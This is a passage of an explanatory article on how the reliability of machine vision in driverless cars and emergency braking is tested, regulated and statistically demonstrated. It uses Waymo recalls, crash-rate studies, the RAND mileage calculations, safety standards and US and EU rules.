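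Other cases are harder to attribute to a failure of vision. In 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because an earlier version of the software could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The crashes alone do not show whether the software failed to detect the barriers, which is plausible for something as thin as a chain, or detected them and judged them unimportant.

A later recall covered 3,791 vehicles that could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. The slowing suggests that the software detected something unusual. It might have estimated the depth wrongly, since depth is hard to see from the surface, or estimated it correctly and driven on anyway. Engineers would need the car's internal record to tell which error occurred, as investigators did after the Uber crash.

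Stopped school buses can expose problems with both seeing objects and reasoning about a scene. US drivers must generally stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus. Waymo said that the lights and sign were not visible from the car's position. A person who saw children getting off would probably have stopped anyway, so the car may have needed better reasoning about the scene as much as a better view. After a software update meant to fix the problem, the school district in Austin reported further violations. Waymo then recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. An update can pass its developers' tests without fixing the fault in every situation where it occurs.

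### Waymo's crash rates

Recalls show what can go wrong, but not how often. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The Waymo cars had no person behind the wheel. The study's authors worked for Waymo, and it appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

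| Crashes with a reported injury | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 92% lower |
| With cyclists | 82% lower |
| With motorcyclists | 82% lower |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |

The researchers counted crashes per mile regardless of fault. They took the rates for human drivers from police records and adjusted them for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas Waymo must report its own.

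This last adjustment makes Waymo look better, but it accounts for little of the reduction. A 92% reduction means that Waymo's rate is 0.08 times the adjusted human rate. Without the adjustment, Waymo's rate would be 0.08/0.68, or about 0.12, times the human rate, a reduction of 88%. An error in the estimate of unreported crashes could therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage but not remove it.

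The comparison has other limits. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and older cars without modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car is probably smaller. Waymo's cars drove these miles in mapped areas of cities with mostly mild weather, and not on motorways. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, has argued that Waymo has not driven far enough to show that it causes fewer deaths, which are much rarer than injuries.

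These rates are for a whole system, so they don't measure how well its cameras recognise objects. Waymo's cars also keep to the speed limit, never get distracted and can ask remote staff for advice. The low rate for crashes with pedestrians shows that a system with imperfect recognition can avoid most of the injuries that human drivers cause, if its other sensors and cautious driving make up for the errors. It doesn't show whether a camera-only system could do the same.

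### Tests of automatic emergency braking

In a controlled test, researchers know how many times the car faced the hazard and can change one condition at a time. Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to react, is the easiest form of machine vision to test this way because many ordinary cars have it.

In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, used dummies to test pedestrian detection in four saloon cars. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs. They hit a child dummy darting out from between two parked cars in 89% of runs. AAA found the systems ineffective at night.

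Crash records show the same weakness in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, reported in 2022 that cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. But it found no difference on unlit roads at night, where many pedestrians die.

Clothing that helps people see a pedestrian can make the systems worse at detecting one. In a study published in January 2025, IIHS drove three cars at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a dark road in either ordinary dark clothes or reflective clothing. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did especially badly when the dummy wore reflective strips like those worn by road workers, who are among the people most likely to stand near fast traffic.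 In headlights, the strips probably appear as a few very bright bands on a dark shape, unlike the pedestrians in most training pictures.

The result is also relevant to the dispute over sensors, since it shows that a well-designed camera system can outperform a poorer one that also has radar. The Forester uses two cameras, whereas the Honda and the Mazda combine a camera with radar. Two cameras side by side can measure distance from the small difference between their pictures, so a pedestrian can stand out as a solid object even in strange clothing. Three cars are too few to rank types of sensor, and the test did not include fog or glare.

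Emergency braking has improved between model years, at least for avoiding other cars. In 2024, AAA tested cars from 2017 and 2018 and 2024 models by driving them toward a stationary dummy car. At speeds up to 35 mph, the older cars avoided a collision in 51% of runs and the newer ones in all of them. At 55 mph, none of the newer cars avoided a collision. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 55 mph needs about two and a half times as much room to stop as one at 35 mph. Its sensors must therefore recognise the obstacle from farther away, when it appears smaller in the image.

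## How can recognition be shown to be reliable enough?

A system that passes every test may still fail in use, but a long run of passes limits how often. Suppose it fails on a share *p* of the cases it meets, and one failure makes the next no more likely. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a system with failure rate *p* would manage this only 5% of the time, a tester who sees it happen can claim with 95% confidence that the real rate is lower than *p*. That requires

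$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

A classifier that got all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images right could still have an error rate as high as 3/50,000, or one in about 16,700. At ten frames a second, that is an error about every 28 minutes. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million images without an error. ImageNet can't be used to establish even the one-in-16,700 rate, because too many of its validation labels are wrong. Successive video frames don't count as separate tests, because errors cluster.

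A system that is only just good enough will almost certainly fail such a test. A system whose true failure rate is half of *p* has a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* tests without a failure. At a tenth of *p*, the chance is 74%.

### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. In 2013, the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

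Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a death. By the same formula, that record ruled out only death rates above about 210 times the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

The required distance also depends on the confidence level demanded. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles. At 99% confidence, it would be about 420 million miles.

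A single failure makes the test longer, because the tester must then rule out that a worse system failed only once by chance. The table gives the test length needed for 95% confidence.

| Failures seen | Tests needed | To show under one error in a million images | To match the human death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | 3.0 million images | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.7/*p* | 4.7 million images | 435 million miles |
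| 2 | 6.3/*p* | 6.3 million images | 578 million miles |
| 5 | 10.5/*p* | 10.5 million images | 964 million miles |

Testers have to choose a row before testing starts. If they plan for no failures, but see one and then extend the test to the second row, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for a fleet of 100 cars. By their method, a fleet that really was 20% safer than human drivers would typically need about 5 billion miles to show a statistically significant advantage.

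After a software update, the test miles may have to be driven again. Miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new one only if the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, and a more accurate network can fail on images that the old one got right. If 100 cars got new software every month, each version would cover 1.8 million miles, enough to rule out only death rates at least 150 times the human rate.

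These figures also assume that the test images match the conditions of use. Suppose a network makes no errors by day but gets one image in 1,000 wrong at night. If 1% of a 50,000-image test set shows night scenes, the network has a 61% chance of making no errors on the test, and its developers would claim an error rate below one in 16,700. In a car that does 30% of its driving at night, the true rate would be about one in 3,300.

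### Ways to need less driving

According to the engineering site GlobalSpec, the RAND report suggests alternatives including virtual testing, scenario tests and pilot studies. All of them rely on assumptions in place of some of the test miles.

Developers can restrict the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds in which a system is meant to work. A shuttle that runs only by day on one campus, for example, never meets fog on a motorway. This makes the task easier but does not shorten the test driving needed to show that the system is safe. If people die half as often per mile on the permitted roads, a driverless car has to match that lower rate, and the distance it must drive without a death to show this doubles to 550 million miles. The car must also detect when it has left its domain. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting degraded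 cameras did not do this in time.

Scenario tests can save far more. If situation *i* arises *e*ᵢ times per mile and the car fails in a share *f*ᵢ of those cases, its overall failure rate per mile is

$$\lambda=\sum_i e_i f_i$$

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and the car is allowed to fail to stop in at most one in 1,000 such cases. That would add at most one crash per 100 million miles. Confirming that the car meets this limit would take 300 million miles on the road, but only 3,000 runs on a test track. To rely on the track test, engineers have to know how often children run out, and the dummy they use has to be about as hard to recognise as a child. A bigger weakness is that the calculation covers only situations somebody thought to include.

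Engineers can do 3,000 runs cheaply in simulation, changing the child's clothes or the position of the sun each time. Simulation works only if the network makes the same mistakes on computer-generated pictures as on real ones, and Dünkel and colleagues' results with generated bad weather give reason to doubt this. Developers can recreate real drives in the simulator and compare the errors, but this checks the simulator only for conditions they have already filmed.

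Near misses, such as sudden braking, happen much more often than crashes, so a fleet can record enough of them for a comparison within weeks. Using them in place of crashes assumes that the ratio between the two is stable, but recognition errors may well change it. A car that detects a pedestrian late brakes hard, which counts as a near miss, while a car that never detects the pedestrian doesn't brake. Software that more often misses objects entirely could therefore have fewer recorded near misses.

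Carmakers can also run new software in cars that people drive, without letting it control them, and record where its output differs from the driver's actions. If the driver brakes for something the software has not detected, engineers learn of the miss at no added risk. They learn little when the driver overlooks the same thing, or when a missed pedestrian steps back onto the kerb and nobody needs to brake. This method also can't show how the software would handle the results of its own steering, which can put a car in positions a human driver would have avoided.

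### Two sensors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000

Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, each of which misses one obstacle in 1,000, and it brakes if either detects something. If the misses are independent, the probability that both sensors miss the same obstacle is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Showing that directly would take three million obstacles, but 3,000 are enough to test each sensor separately. This apparent reduction in testing makes redundancy very attractive to anyone who has to prove that a car is safe.

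Now suppose both sensors work perfectly in good weather, but each misses one obstacle in ten in heavy, wet snow, which can stick to both. If 1% of obstacles appear in such snow, each sensor still misses one in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses during snow are independent, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as before. If instead 1% of each sensor's misses came from something that always blinded both, and the rest were independent, both would miss about one obstacle in 91,000.

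Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, because each sensor scores one in 1,000 in all of them. Engineers have to test both sensors on the same obstacles, in the conditions most likely to affect both. Besides weather, shared training data and software can cause both to fail. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled pictures can make the same mistake, and a single program that handles both sensors' reports can fail to act on either, as in the Tempe crash, where radar and lidar each detected the pedestrian in time.

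### Safety cases

No single test covers all of this, so developers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long combined different kinds of evidence in a safety case. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place, with evidence for each step.

The developer of a delivery robot might mainly claim that it will not injure anyone on one campus at up to 1.5 metres per second. If the robot reacts within half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in about 1.3 metres. The developer then needs to show that it detects people within, say, three metres, where they fill much of the picture. The developer might also claim that a laser scanner stops the robot for any solid object, whether or not the camera has recognised it, and that a collision at walking pace seldom causes injury. The evidence would include track tests,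 brake measurements and records from supervised trials.

In an argument like this, the recognition network only needs to be as good as the rest of the design requires. A reviewer can also see which assumption the argument depends on most, and ask what happens if a person is lying on the ground below the scanner's beam.

A safety case can make a dangerous machine seem safe. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. People assessing recognition software could easily make the same mistake, because high average accuracy looks like evidence for nearly any claim.

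### What ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 ask

Older car-safety standards deal mainly with broken parts and faulty code. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm from systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Developers who follow it must identify the conditions that trigger such errors, test the dangerous situations they know about and search for ones they don't. They must also set a criterion for acceptable risk, plan enough testing to check it and keep watching for new problems after the car goes on sale.

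ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to machine learning in road vehicles. Developers following it translate safety goals for the whole vehicle into requirements for the trained network, and treat the training and test data as part of the design. For a pedestrian detector, they specify which ages, poses, clothes and lighting the pictures must cover, and explain why that coverage is enough.

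UL 4600 covers products that operate without human supervision and is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, including what the perception system may miss or misclassify, and calls for independent assessment. Developers must also choose measurements that would show in service if one of their claims is false. For example, if the case depends on the detector never losing a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second, the fleet should record every time that happens.

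None of the three sets a numerical target for recognition, such as a minimum recall for pedestrians. This is sensible up to a point, since the recall a vehicle needs depends on its speed, tracking software and other sensors. But developers then have to choose the number themselves, so two companies can follow the same standard with very different ideas of what is safe enough.

### The US rule on emergency braking

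The US has a pass-or-fail test for one use of machine vision. Federal safety standard 127, issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The current text is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. To pass, the car must not touch the target. It must avoid a stopped car from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without the driver braking. In tests from 70 to 100 km/h, the testers also apply the brakes moderately, one second after the car's warning. The pedestrian tests use dummies.

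| Dummy | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing with their back to the car | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The test conditions are much narrower than ordinary driving. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain, fog or smoke. Testers do not drive towards or away from a low sun. "Day" means at least 2,000 lux and "dark" means at most 0.2 lux, so the tests leave out dusk and most lit streets at night. Testers use the child dummy only by day, although the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed far more children at night.

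The standard also requires the system to keep checking for faults, including blocked sensors, and to warn the driver. To limit false alarms, it includes two tests in which the car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. Many other things can also cause false alarms. Land Line reports that lorry drivers have complained of emergency braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve.

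The standard also does not set a failure rate or a number of runs. By the exact version of the formula above, a car that passed 20 identical runs could still fail in up to 14% of such cases. The rule can expose a poor system, but a pass is weak evidence of reliability.

Carmakers have until September 1, 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate, and small manufacturers have a year longer. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to add two years to both deadlines. The proposal is open to public comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

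Nearly all new cars have some form of emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have completed a voluntary pledge to install it. The dispute is over how well the rule, FMVSS 127, requires it to work. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that a carmakers' association asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025, and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says the association calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. The association objects in particular to the tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and warns that cars could brake erratically.

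*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the opposing view of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. The group calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same government department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The early test results support the carmakers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but the systems were weak at high speed and in the dark, where better braking would help most.

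### EU law on machines and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and covers factory robots and many other machines, but not ordinary cars. If a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it before sale. This requirement would clearly cover a system that keeps learning while it guards a robot arm. It is less clear whether it covers networks whose weights stay fixed after training, which include most recognition networks. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate.

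The EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" from AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and unexpected conditions, for example with backup systems. Test data must be representative of the intended use. The provider decides what level is appropriate, guided by technical standards.

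These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as biometric identification, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The duties mostly don't apply to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

### Can fleet records settle the matter?

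The case for relying on fleet records is stronger than it was in 2016. Google had 55 driverless cars when Kalra and Paddock wrote, but a recent Waymo recall covered 3,791. If each drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than two years. The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's published comparison are already more than enough to assess injuries. Real driving also involves the true mix of streets, weather and people, including situations that nobody would have put in a scenario test.

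Rare events are the main problem. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would come up about 27 times in 275 million miles. Even if the cars handled it correctly all 27 times, their true failure rate in that situation could still be one in ten. There may be hundreds of such situations, and the cars could fail badly in several of them and still have an excellent average. A record from Phoenix is also weak evidence of how the cars would handle snow in Minneapolis, and pooling miles from many software versions assumes that no update introduced a dangerous fault.

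Kalra and Paddock's strongest objection applies to a fleet of any size. They asked whether a company could demonstrate safety by driving its cars before releasing them to the public, but a large fleet on public roads exposes people to the risk before it has been measured. Safety is harder to demonstrate for household and delivery robots, because they have no equivalent of the police crash records that supply the human benchmark for cars.

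Fleet records are the best available evidence on average injury rates but weak evidence on rare hazards. They would be most useful if regulators let a fleet grow in steps as its record improved, in line with Kalra and Paddock's call for rules that adapt as the technology develops. The 100-car fleet they consider could cover the 4 million miles needed for the injury comparison in about nine weeks. After a major update, the fleet would have to drive those miles again unless the developer could show that the old ones still counted.
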